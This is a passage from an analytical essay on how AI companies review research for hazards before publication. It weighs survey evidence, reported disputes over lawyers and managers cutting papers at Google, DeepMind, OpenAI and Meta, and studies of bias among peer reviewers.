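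Learning about AI safety may persuade people that publication can do harm, in which case a company could make its review more acceptable by teaching its researchers about the risks. Or people who already worry about harm may both read about AI safety and support review, in which case training might achieve little. A single survey can't distinguish these explanations. Either way, the result suggests that researchers on a company's safety team will accept review more readily than those who have never taken an interest in AI safety.

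Interest in AI safety appeared to be growing. In a 2016 survey of researchers from the same conferences, 49% wanted the field to have more priority, compared with 68% in the later survey. Zhang and colleagues had updated the definition of AI safety after consulting safety researchers, which may explain some of the increase. If interest has continued to grow, support for review may have grown too, but this is a guess based on a correlation.

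Zhang and colleagues showed each respondent three of seven parts of a research project and asked how important it was to share them. Eighty-four percent said a high-level description of the methods must always be shared, but only 22% said this of the trained model. Most thought researchers should almost always share their results and a detailed account of their methods, and should be encouraged but not required to share code and training data. University and industry researchers gave similar answers.

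These norms suggest that authors' reactions depend on what a reviewer cuts as well as on who the reviewer is. Many researchers consider delaying the release of attack code optional, but most hold a norm against removing a result, which Nicholas Carlini says Google's lawyers did. If lawyers tend to cut findings while technical peers tend to delay code, researchers could come to resent lawyers because of the changes they request, not because of their profession. A fair comparison would have both kinds of reviewer request the same change.

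The respondents also differ from the people who go through company review. They were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities, and their work had less influence as measured by the h-index, which combines how many papers a researcher publishes with how often those papers are cited. Zhang and colleagues add that they may have missed industry researchers who work mainly on products because of the conferences they chose. Men made up 91% of respondents, which reflects the gender imbalance in the field.

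### Surveys since 2019

In Axios' *Exclusive survey* (2023), computer science professors at leading American research universities said they would rather have a new federal AI department or a global regulator oversee AI than leave it to Congress, the White House or the private sector. This resembles the 2019 preference for international bodies over companies. But the respondents were all professors, who don't need a company's permission to publish.

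Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* reports that AI experts at universities are much more likely than those in industry to lack confidence that companies will use AI responsibly. Zhang and colleagues' sample leaned towards universities, so it may understate how much industry researchers trust companies. Working at a company may increase people's trust in it, or people who distrust companies may avoid working for them. Either way, researchers who go through company review are probably less suspicious of companies than the average AI researcher.

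The largest recent survey is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers. They analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organizations. The response rate was only 7.6%, and people who care about AI's effects on society were probably more likely to reply.

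Two thirds of the respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for what those systems do. This suggests some openness to hazard review, since an author who accepts responsibility for the consequences has a reason to want a second opinion. A majority also thought that the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities, which suggests that many researchers would be wary of a second opinion from someone protecting a company.

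O'Donovan and colleagues also asked respondents what worried them most about AI. Nearly a quarter of the answers concerned how people use it, including malicious use and blind trust. The team sees this as some evidence of a moral division of labour, in which scientists are responsible for the research and society is responsible for its uses. An author who thinks this way may consider hazard review misdirected, whoever conducts it, because they blame the person who misuses the paper. This view seems to conflict with that of the two thirds who would hold creators responsible, though people may think differently about building a product and publishing a method.

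The survey came closest to comparing professions when it asked whether computer scientists are best placed to understand AI's risks. Similar shares of researchers in universities, companies and the public sector agreed, so the belief doesn't seem to depend on who employs them. Researchers who hold it would presumably prefer a technical peer to a lawyer as a reviewer. But understanding how a model can fail is different from knowing how a criminal would use a paper, and the survey didn't ask whether respondents would want a security expert or a social scientist to judge that risk.

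Social scientists might have some trouble persuading machine learning researchers. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025), an earlier report on the same survey, found that researchers would like human values to shape AI but ignore work from the social sciences. At some labs, the policy staff who might review a paper for hazards are social scientists. Researchers who have never read such work may be slow to accept a ruling based on it, though ignoring the field doesn't mean they reject it.

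Industry researchers' answers also give some reason to think that technical peers can disagree with their employers. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 43% of respondents in industry thought AI companies should train models on text and images only with the creator's explicit permission, close to the 47% in universities. Such a rule would be expensive for many of the companies that employ them. However, an employee risks nothing by saying so in a survey, and could risk a good deal by refusing to approve a paper the company wants to publish.

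*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports a survey in which 56% of respondents opposed official AI-written reviews of conference submissions and 44% supported them. This result gives little indication of how machine learning researchers would choose between a lawyer and a colleague to review research hazards, because the comparison was between people and machines, and conference reviewers mostly assess a paper's quality.

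A limited search found no survey from 2025 or 2026 that repeats Zhang and colleagues' questions about trust in organizations or review before publication, so it is unclear whether support for review is still near 59%. Companies' actions may have changed what researchers picture when they hear "review before publication." In 2019, a prominent example was OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2. The company published its paper with a small version of the model and held back the full version for eight months, citing possible malicious use. A researcher today might instead think of DeepMind's six-month embargo on some papers to keep a competitive edge. That could lower support for review even among researchers who are more worried about hazards than they were in 2019.

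### From stated trust to accepting a refusal

Trust in an organization can be a poor guide to trust in the people who work there. A researcher who thinks Facebook would shape AI badly may still accept a former co-author's judgement about a dangerous dataset, even if that person works at Facebook's laboratory, and a researcher who trusts Google in general may think its lawyers know nothing about language models. The 2019 question was about what an organization would do with great power over AI, while an author in hazard review has to decide whether a particular reviewer has understood the paper and has trustworthy motives.

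Supporting review in principle is also easier than accepting a refusal. Researchers answering a survey may imagine other people's reckless papers going through review. An author whose own paper is delayed could lose credit for the discovery to a competing team. The answers don't show how many of the 59% would still support review after such a delay, or whether it would matter to them that the refusal came from an authority in their own field.

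Zhang and colleagues asked researchers who opposed others working on lethal autonomous weapons what they would do if their own organization took on such work. 75% said they would avoid the work themselves, 42% said they would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing. Researchers evidently don't regard every decision by an employer as binding. But delaying a paper is a much less serious decision than working on weapons, and saying in a survey that you would resign is easier than resigning.

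A survey could ask a similar question about publication. Respondents would imagine that a reviewer had told them to withhold their code for six months, and say whether they would comply, appeal or look for another employer. The reviewer's job would be chosen at random, but the request and the reason for it would stay the same, so any difference in the answers would be due to the reviewer's job. The survey would need a large sample. If 524 people were divided equally among a researcher, a lawyer and a press officer, and about 60% said they would comply, it could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more between any two reviewers.

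Even a survey like this would measure what people expect to do, and work by Tyler, Huo and Lind suggests that such predictions are unreliable. A researcher who expects to defy any lawyer might comply with one who is careful and polite, and might resent a colleague's ruling they had expected to accept. Interviews with authors whose papers received ethics flags avoid this problem because those authors are describing a review they have been through.

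## What do legal and communications staff contribute, and when do researchers object?

Lawyers and press officers can catch problems in a paper that another researcher would probably miss, and they have no stake in the authors' careers. But their job is to reduce risk to the company, which only sometimes overlaps with the hazard the research poses. Researchers at Google and Meta have complained publicly about changes that protected the company. Researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI have made similar complaints, although the published accounts don't show that lawyers or press officers were the reviewers.

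### The case for lawyers and press officers

Suppose a team finds that a language model can reproduce long passages of a novel, and writes in its draft that the model does so "illegally". A fellow researcher will check whether the model produced the text. Whether reproducing it breaks the law depends on the country, the licence and how much of the novel the model reproduced, and few machine learning researchers know the rules. A lawyer can correct or narrow the claim. This helps the team, because a legal mistake on the first page gives critics an excuse to dismiss the experiment.

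The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, two business groups, describe legal review of drafts as routine in *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). They argue that it makes documents more accurate, for example when a lawyer notices that a draft presents one employee's speculation as the company's conclusion. They also warn about employees who write "this is negligence" when they only mean that somebody made a mistake. The groups filed the brief in support of Meta and are mainly concerned with lawsuits rather than readers, but both corrections would improve most papers.

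Lawyers can also tell an employer to stop. Courts keep lawyer-client conversations confidential partly so that clients will disclose bad ideas to someone who can talk them out of acting on them. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District’s Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* repeats an old remark that half of a decent lawyer's practice is telling would-be clients "that they are damned fools and should stop". A company about to release a dataset full of private messages might ignore a junior researcher but listen to its chief lawyer.

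A limited search found no comparable defence of communications staff as reviewers of research, so the case for them rests on what their job teaches them. For example, in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025), a former Meta researcher says that 44% of people using Meta's virtual reality headsets reported harm in the previous three weeks. A newspaper could easily turn this into "nearly half of users abused". But the most common harm he lists is rudeness, at 39%, while 14% reported physical sexual advances. A good press officer would foresee the headline and ask the researcher to put the breakdown first, which would make the finding clearer without making it less alarming.

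Press officers also have some idea of how many people will hear about a paper. An attack described in a company blog post will probably reach more criminals than one in a specialist workshop, so a press officer might suggest publishing quietly or waiting until other companies have fixed the flaw. Press officers can't judge whether the attack works, and they may be tempted to make bad news sound better. Twitter's rule that its communications team could not change the interpretation of findings was one way to get the team's advice while avoiding that temptation's effect on the paper.

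### When legal liability follows harm

A company lawyer has a good reason to prevent harm if the company would have to pay for it, as with a leaked phone number. Liability is a much worse guide when the harm is hard to trace. Suppose one paper prints a phone number and causes $10,000 of harm, with a 50% chance that the company has to pay. A second paper explains an attack that causes $10 million of harm, but the crimes are so hard to connect to the paper that the company has only a one in 10,000 chance of paying. The expected cost to the company is $5,000 for the first paper and $1,000 for the second. A lawyer who counted only liability would worry five times as much about the first paper, though it did a thousandth of the harm. Papers on attacking AI systems often resemble the second one, because people who misuse them rarely reveal which papers they used.

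Learning about a harm can increase a company's liability. Savage (2025), in *Statement of Cayce Savage*, gives an example from her time leading research on young people's safety in virtual reality at Meta. She says that if Meta acknowledged the children using its headsets, it would have to remove them to comply with COPPA, an American law that restricts the data companies may collect from children under 13. By her account, Meta deliberately avoided collecting data on how many there were. If she is right, counting the children would have made them easier to protect but also increased the company's legal risk.

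A paper showing that a company's chatbot gives teenagers dangerous advice would create the same conflict. It would warn parents but also help anyone who wanted to sue the company. A lawyer could advise the company to fix the chatbot, which would reduce both the harm and the liability. But that would cost much more than cutting a paragraph from the paper.

### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Google added a "sensitive topics" review to its existing checks of papers for problems such as leaked trade secrets. Three employees told Reuters that the new review began in June 2020. According to Reuters' report in Insurance Journal, researchers were to consult legal, policy and public relations teams on subjects that included face analysis, location data, the oil industry, China, telecoms and bias in Google's own services. Face analysis and location data could plausibly involve harm to outsiders,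 while the oil industry, China and telecoms look more like commercial or diplomatic worries. An internal page said that innocent-looking projects could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues", but an author could not tell from that which kind of issue had put a topic on the list.

Reuters described changes to three papers, including one about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but said they need not hide from "the real challenges". A draft had warned of disinformation, unfair results and political polarization. The published version says the systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The authors also removed every reference to Google products. The published paper credited no Google researchers,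 and Reuters could not determine why.

The story does not give the manager's profession, so the "positive tone" instruction is poor evidence about how researchers react to lawyers or press officers. People often quote it as an example of public relations taking over science, and it does sound like public relations, but the manager could have been a computer scientist.

In the second paper, on understanding foreign languages, the researchers softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate after a request from "company reviewers". The change was fairly minor. The published paper still says that they used Google Translate and had to "review and fix inaccurate translations", so a reader can infer that Google Translate made mistakes.

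The third was the training-data paper, and the story does not identify which reviewer asked for it to cut its discussion of legal risks. One employee called the process a "long-haul", with more than 100 email exchanges between authors and reviewers. Those emails could have been a real negotiation or repeated refusals, so the count doesn't show how much say the authors had.

Margaret Mitchell, a senior scientist who helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, was among four staff researchers who told Reuters that Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of harm. She said that if Google blocked appropriate research "on grounds that are not in line with high-quality peer review", it would have a serious censorship problem. Her objection is to the grounds for blocking a paper, so it would apply equally to a scientist who blocked one to protect the company. Taken literally, it would also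 rule out much of hazard review, because peer reviewers mainly judge whether research is sound, and a sound paper can still help a criminal. Mitchell probably didn't have such papers in mind, since the ones in dispute described harms from Google's own technology.

Jeff Dean, then a senior vice president at Google, had defended the company earlier that month in a dispute over a paper by Timnit Gebru, who led the ethics team with Mitchell. Gebru said Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish research on how AI that mimics speech could disadvantage marginalized people. Google said it had accepted her resignation. Dean said the paper dwelled on potential harms without discussing efforts to address them. He added that Google supported AI ethics research and was working on its review process, because "too many checks and balances can become cumbersome". Google declined to comment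 on the Reuters story, and Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through the sensitive topics review.

Dean was a scientist, later the chief scientist of DeepMind, and he made a criticism that an ordinary peer reviewer might make, but this did not settle the dispute. The case is extreme because Gebru's job was at stake. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that a company can end such conflicts by having a researcher deliver the refusal.

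### Commercial motives at DeepMind and OpenAI

The 2025 complaints about Google DeepMind come mainly from a Financial Times investigation. It drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind tightened its vetting and delayed some papers to protect its lead in AI, and that it refused to publish others, including papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main AI model.

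DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News. ITdaily reports that the company wanted to avoid appearing "hostile". A hazard reviewer might also delay such a paper to give OpenAI time to fix the weaknesses, but would make sure someone told OpenAI about them and would set a publication date. A reviewer worried about looking hostile might do neither, in which case the weaknesses would continue to put people at risk.

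DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research. It said it was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Lawyers and communications staff are not named as reviewers in the reply or the complaints. ITdaily attributes the embargoes to DeepMind's management, so researchers seem to have objected to commercial motives in general.

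One researcher told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer". Another said that the company had come to care more about its product and less about research for the public good. The complaint about careers would apply to any long delay, even one that prevented a disaster, so hazard reviewers with excellent motives should still expect to hear it. The complaint about priorities depends on why the company imposed the delay.

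When he left DeepMind, Carlini argued that no single organization can work out how to make advanced AI safe, so researchers at different organizations need to talk about what they are doing. On this view, reviewers who hold back any paper they have doubts about may be making people less safe.

According to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*, some employees felt in 2025 that the extra review at Meta's FAIR laboratory limited their scientific freedom, and Yann LeCun, Meta's top AI researcher, considered stepping down, partly for other reasons. Meta said that it had not prevented researchers from publishing, according to heise online's *FAIR*. The accounts do not identify the new reviewers, so this case also provides little evidence about lawyers.

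At OpenAI, the dispute was about economics. Tom Cunningham left the company's economic research team in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarizes reporting by WIRED. At least one other team member also left. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses, and that it preferred positive findings, such as its estimate that AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

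Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded in an internal message that the company should talk about hard subjects. He added that because OpenAI puts AI into the world, people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes". This could mean that OpenAI should work on solutions as well as describe problems, which is reasonable. It could also justify holding back any bad finding until OpenAI has a solution to announce with it. Delaying a forecast of job losses, for example, would give workers and governments less time to prepare.

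OpenAI spokesperson Rob Friedlander said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. OpenAI also brings in outside economists part-time to "lead their own work". Both are evidence that OpenAI values economic research, but a company can publish more papers and still hold back the ones it dislikes.

None of these accounts names a lawyer or press officer who edited a paper at OpenAI. The closest connection is that Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whom Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* describes as an expert in damage control. There is no report that Chatterji has turned down a paper, but if he did, the researchers would be hearing from a fellow economist whose boss manages the company's external relations, and they might reasonably wonder whose judgement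 it was. The arrangement could therefore make researchers suspicious of a reviewer from their own field.

### Meta's lawyers and child safety

The Meta case is the only one in which the accounts clearly identify lawyers as the reviewers. The research was about Meta's users rather than machine learning, and the lawyers often intervened before there was anything to publish. Even so, the case has produced far more detail than the others about what happens when lawyers decide what researchers may ask and write.

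In September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers accused the company of using lawyers to screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive safety research. AFP's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025) reports that Meta did this after Congress scrutinized it in 2021. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had leaked damaging information about the company that year.

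Sattizahn told a Senate subcommittee that researchers in sensitive areas needed a legal partner's approval for their plans, data and reports. He said that when his studies found virtual reality was worse for women, Meta told him to describe the harm as an industry-wide problem, then removed questions about psychological harm from his research because the answers were too "risky" to know. He also said Meta demanded that he erase evidence that children in Germany had received sexual demands while using its headsets. He generally blames "Meta", or its leadership and lawyers together, so it isn't clear whether lawyers gave all of these orders.

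Savage said a legal counterpart told her what she could study and checked that her reports would not create "risk" for Meta if they became public. By early 2023, the checks had grown so strict that she doubted she could have published her reports from early 2022. She also felt that pressing the matter would put her job at risk.

Members of the U.S. Senate (2025) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, with further details from the whistleblowers' documents. Under a "Social Issues Protocol", research on subjects such as suicide and eating disorders needed extra review. Researchers could not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image. Meta's legal staff reportedly justified this rule by citing "regulatory concerns" and the company's reputation. Concern for participants could also justify such a rule, since these questions can upset a vulnerable teenager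 and an ethics committee would want safeguards.

Some of the lawyers' advice is easier to defend. AFP reports that Meta told researchers to avoid calling things "illegal" or saying that something "violates" a particular law. A psychologist whose survey shows that strangers asked children for nude photographs may not know which laws that breaks in each country, and can drop the word "illegal" without losing the finding. Removing a question about distress is much more serious, because the researchers then have no finding on distress to report.

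Meta denies the allegations. Its spokeswoman Dani Lever said the claims used cherry-picked examples to build a "predetermined and false narrative". Another spokesperson, Andy Stone, said there was never "any blanket prohibition" on research with young people, KMJ reported. That may be true, but it doesn't contradict the whistleblowers, who mostly complained that lawyers had blocked particular questions and topics.

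Documents from the time support part of their account. The District of Columbia is suing Meta over harm to teenagers, and in October 2025 a D.C. Superior Court judge examined four documents in which Meta researchers discussed lawyers' advice. In two, researchers relayed advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators could use those findings. In another, researchers described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of lawsuits. The judge noted that the advice included the words "remove", "block" and "limit", and that Meta had not challenged the documents' accuracy.

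The judge ruled that Meta could not keep the documents confidential. Legal advice loses its protection if a client seeks it to commit a crime, fraud or similar misconduct, and she found probable cause to believe that Meta had done so. Probable cause is a low standard, and she said she was not deciding whether Meta had committed misconduct. Meta called the conversations "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

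Two California courts considered the same documents in January 2026 and sided with Meta. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, the federal judge had sworn statements from employees, which the District's judge had declined to consider, and found no evidence that Meta had destroyed the underlying research. The state judge held that lawyers may confidentially advise a client on the direction of its research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation. In July, Meta failed to get the District's order overturned. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026) reports that the appeal court found no "clear and indisputable error", a demanding standard that allows an order to stand even if it is wrong.

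These rulings are about confidentiality and do not settle whether the lawyers' advice was good for teenagers. The California decisions suggest that such advice can be legal. They also make the whistleblowers' broader claims about destroyed evidence harder to accept without more proof, though the four documents do not cover Sattizahn's account of Germany. It is reasonably clear that lawyers asked researchers to change or limit research on harm, and did so to reduce the company's liability.

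### What the researchers objected to

A researcher who complains about "the lawyers" may dislike having a lawyer as reviewer, distrust the lawyer's motives, doubt that the lawyer understands the work, or resent the process. These objections call for different remedies. For example, hiring a lawyer with a machine learning degree would help with doubts about competence but not with distrust of motives.

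| Case | Reviewer, according to the accounts | Profession | Motive | Competence | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2020 | Legal, policy and public relations teams for consultation; a senior manager on tone | No clear objection | Protecting Google's image | Hinted at in Mitchell's appeal to expertise and peer review | Late requests; over 100 email exchanges on one paper |
| DeepMind, 2025 | Management | No objection reported | Putting competition before science | No objection reported | More vetting and long delays |
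| OpenAI, 2025 | Nobody named | No objection reported | Advocacy for the company | No objection reported | Review from "so many different angles", in Miles Brundage's words on leaving in 2024 |
| Meta child safety, 2025 | Lawyers | Lawyers blamed, but for what they did | Avoiding knowledge and liability | Little sign of it | Approval at every stage |

Researchers complain about motive in every case but rarely about competence. This is surprising, since a lawyer could easily be accused of misunderstanding a technical paper. The way the complaints became public may explain it. A researcher is unlikely to call a journalist or testify to the Senate over a lawyer's technical mistake, so complaints about competence could be common without appearing in these accounts. The accounts also leave out the papers that lawyers improved, since those gave researchers no reason to protest.

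Even at Meta, the evidence that researchers object to reviewers because they are lawyers is weak. Savage would presumably have been just as unhappy if a psychologist had told her not to study what was happening to children. Sattizahn says that Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, argued one-to-one with researchers who questioned the new restrictions, and Sattizahn doesn't seem to have found this more acceptable because Bosworth was a technologist.

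However, motive and profession are hard to separate completely, since a company lawyer's client is the company. Researchers who distrust every legal reviewer may be reasoning sensibly from what lawyers are paid to do, and the experiments on expected bias suggest that courtesy will do little to change their minds. A company could limit its lawyers to narrower tasks, such as correcting legal claims and removing private data, and have somebody else decide about hazards. Researchers would then have less reason to see a conflict of interest in every edit.

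Confidentiality is another reason to divide the work this way. In May 2026, a federal magistrate judge in the California litigation ordered Meta to produce the original version of a slide deck that its lawyers had wanted changed, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). The judge let Meta keep the lawyers' messages about the changes private, so people outside the company may learn what changed without learning why. If a lawyer handles hazard review the same way, an outside auditor could find it very hard to tell whether a cut protected the public or the company.

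## Do fellow researchers judge hazard well and impartially?

Judging hazards takes more than knowing whether a method works, and technical peers often have a stake in the answer, even though they are the obvious reviewers if a company restricts its lawyers to legal questions. The best evidence on peer judgment comes from journals and grant committees, whose reviewers assess the quality of research rather than its danger. Peers did withhold dangerous work from 1940, when a committee of American physicists began keeping papers on uranium out of the journals.

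### Knowing that a method works and knowing who would misuse it

Suppose a paper describes how to make a chatbot imitate a particular person's writing from 20 of their emails. A technical peer can run the code, notice that it fails on newer models, and estimate that a competent programmer would need two days to repeat the work. But whether this matters depends on fraudsters, who may already have an easier trick or may not employ anyone who can program. A fraud detective would have some idea, while most machine learning researchers would be guessing. The detective would still need the peer to check whether the method works before predicting how criminals will use it.

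Some computing conferences already divide this work between peer reviewers and an ethics committee. In *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) recommend that peer reviewers flag worrying papers for a separate ethics committee to review. They suggest making this committee smaller than the usual review panel and drawing its members from more disciplines. They also quote a warning from USENIX Security, a computer security conference, that university boards vetting research on people are not expected to understand security research well. So neither peers nor these boards have all the relevant knowledge. The recommendation rests on the working group's experience, though, and Cranor and colleagues do not test whether mixed committees judge harm better than peers do.

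Security researchers also have a custom that leaves reviewers with less to predict. Researchers who find a flaw in a product tell its maker before they publish, and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy considers 45 to 90 days' notice consistent with their ethical duties. A peer can check that they gave notice without knowing how criminals behave. The custom is less useful when there is no maker who can fix the problem, as may be the case when a paper explains how to train a dangerous model from scratch.

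Even brilliant peers can misjudge a hazard, as nuclear physicists did in the 1930s. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* describes how the physicist Leo Szilard had warned British colleagues by 1935 that a nuclear chain reaction might cause a disaster. They thought his proposed reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the versions he was then considering. In January 1939 Szilard learned that other scientists had discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei. When he urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, Fermi answered, "Nuts!"

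Fermi doubted that a splitting nucleus would release enough neutrons to split others. By mid-March he, Szilard and their colleagues had estimated that it released about two, which made a chain reaction just about possible. Niels Bohr and the leading French team still thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. Weart thinks the French were entirely right about the bombs physicists then had in mind, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. Nobody had seriously considered isolating a large quantity of uranium's rare fissionable form or making plutonium, the two materials used in the bombs of 1945.

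These physicists correctly judged the design they were considering but didn't anticipate the designs that would follow. A peer reviewing an attack on today's language models could easily make the same mistake. Szilard was a physicist too, and he had no better data than Fermi. By his account, both men wanted to be conservative, but for Fermi this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, and for Szilard it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions. Physics can't settle which attitude is better. The story favours Szilard, since people remember the warnings that came true, but it suggests that a company can't get good judgement about uncertain dangers just by picking its best scientist.

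Authors may find it even harder to judge the hazard of their own ideas. Louis Turner, a Princeton physicist, had written a letter to a journal about getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium. In May 1940 he asked Szilard whether to withhold it. Turner thought the letter was too speculative to do harm, but said someone else should decide. His idea that reactors could make plutonium went unpublished, and Weart traces the Nagasaki bomb to it.

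### Friends, rivals and people who share a belief

A peer may go easy on a paper by a friend, or by someone who might review the peer's own paper next month. These pressures are probably stronger inside a company than at a conference, where reviewers are usually anonymous. They are stronger still if authors choose their reviewers, as they did for technical review at Twitter.

A reviewer can gain six months on a rival team by calling its paper dangerous. Hazard is an unusually respectable excuse for delay, because a reviewer who exaggerates a danger looks responsible.

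Peers can also be partial without liking or disliking anyone. Someone who has spent ten years attacking language models probably believes that publishing attacks makes the models safer. That may well be true, but the reviewer has to decide whether a particular paper is an exception, and may find that hard after building a career on that belief. A peer who works on similar attacks also has a personal reason to avoid setting a precedent for withholding them.

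Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, give some evidence that shared beliefs affect reviewers' judgments. They studied reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*, which asks reviewers to judge only whether the science is valid. They measured how close each reviewer was to the authors by counting the co-authorship links between them. On a scale from 1 (reject) to 4 (accept), reviewers scored manuscripts about 0.11 points higher for each link closer they were to the authors.

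Co-authors were generous, possibly out of friendship. Reviewers who had only written with an author's co-author also gave higher scores than more distant reviewers, though neither of these groups had much to gain from favouritism. Teplitskiy and colleagues infer that connected researchers tend to belong to the same "school of thought" and like each other's work for that reason. They had no independent measure of quality, so the close reviewers may have been too kind or the distant ones too harsh. The effect was also small compared with the general disagreement among reviewers, whose agreement scored only 0.19, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

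The usual way to deal with a conflict of interest is to exclude the authors' friends and collaborators from reviewing. If shared beliefs cause much of the bias, this won't remove it. An AI lab also can't easily find technical peers on its own staff who have no ties to the authors, because they all work at the same institution. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite a study of a Swedish fellowship competition in which reviewers gave applicants from their own institution an extra 0.22 points on a 4-point scale.

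There is less evidence about rivalry. Teplitskiy and colleagues mention an experiment by Balietti and others in which stronger competition produced more self-serving reviews of creative work. They also cite a 1985 survey of applicants for American cancer research grants, in which nearly 40% saw the review system as an "old boys' network" and more than 30% thought reviewers stole applicants' ideas. The survey can't show how often reviewers stole ideas, but it shows that scientists can be quite suspicious of the scientists who judge them.

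### Do peers favour work close to their own?

Two large studies of medical research grants appear to disagree about how reviewers treat work close to their own. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that reviewers favoured such work but were also better at judging it. Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers were harder on it.

In a 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li studied almost 100,000 funding applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists score them. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so simply comparing applicants who had close reviewers with those who didn't would have confused closeness with quality. Li therefore compared applicants who were reviewed at the same meeting and had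 been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of long-serving members. Long-serving members had similar scientific qualifications to temporary ones but more influence.

Li also needed to know how good the rejected projects were. Applicants for these grants have often nearly finished the research when they apply, and they publish it even if they get no money. She matched application titles to papers that came out too soon for the grant to have affected them, and measured quality by the papers' citations.

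Teplitskiy and colleagues, citing Li's published article, report that applicants' chances of funding rose by 2.2% for each additional long-serving committee member who had cited them. But committees with close reviewers were also better at telling strong projects from weak ones. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports Li's estimate that excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by around 3%. She concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias. The experts' advantage is fairly small, and this result depends on treating citations as a good measure of quality.

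Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 research proposals to each of 142 accomplished medical researchers, which produced 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them. Boudreau and colleagues measured how close each proposal was to the reviewer's own work by comparing the proposal's standard keywords with those of the reviewer's papers.

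The reviewers furthest from a proposal's topic scored it about one point higher than the closest reviewers did. Boudreau and colleagues think that close experts notice more in a proposal, and that most of the extra things they notice are problems. In *Tough Crowd*, Krisch reports a separate 2016 study that also found the harshest critics were often those who knew the field best.

| | Li | Boudreau and colleagues |
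|---|---|---|
| What made a reviewer close | Had cited the applicant | Had published on similar topics |
| Did reviewers know the applicant's name? | Yes | No |
| How they decided | Discussed in committee, then voted | Scored alone |
| Effect of closeness | More likely to fund | Lower scores |

Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict. Boudreau and colleagues point out that NIH reviewers knew the applicants' names and talked to each other, so they could recognize a colleague and argue for that person's project. Reviewers in the experiment could do neither. The two studies also measured different kinds of closeness. Citing someone suggests that you think well of their work, whereas sharing a topic with them doesn't. Scientists may therefore judge ideas in their field harshly but still favor people they respect. The studies don't prove this, since they also differed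 in the type of grant and the range of reviewers' expertise.

Hazard review inside a company is more like review by an NIH committee than like the experiment, because the reviewer knows the authors and probably spends time with them. Hiding the authors' names would achieve little at a lab where everybody knows which team works on what.

These results are also hard to apply because a reviewer who is harsh about a paper's quality may still underestimate its hazard. An expert who finds five reasons why an attack won't work will give the paper a low score and also consider it fairly safe. Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers also marked down the most novel proposals, possibly because experts misunderstand ideas outside their usual framework. Reviewers could underestimate a new kind of attack in the same way, and so underestimate its hazard. The British physicists did much the same with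 Szilard's chain reaction, although their technical objections were sound.

### When bias outweighs knowledge

Suppose a paper's hazard has some true value on a 10-point scale, and a company wants a reviewer whose ratings are close to it. A reviewer's average error is the bias, and the standard deviation measures how much the ratings scatter around their own average. Statisticians often combine the two in the mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between a rating and the truth:

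mean squared error = bias² + standard deviation²

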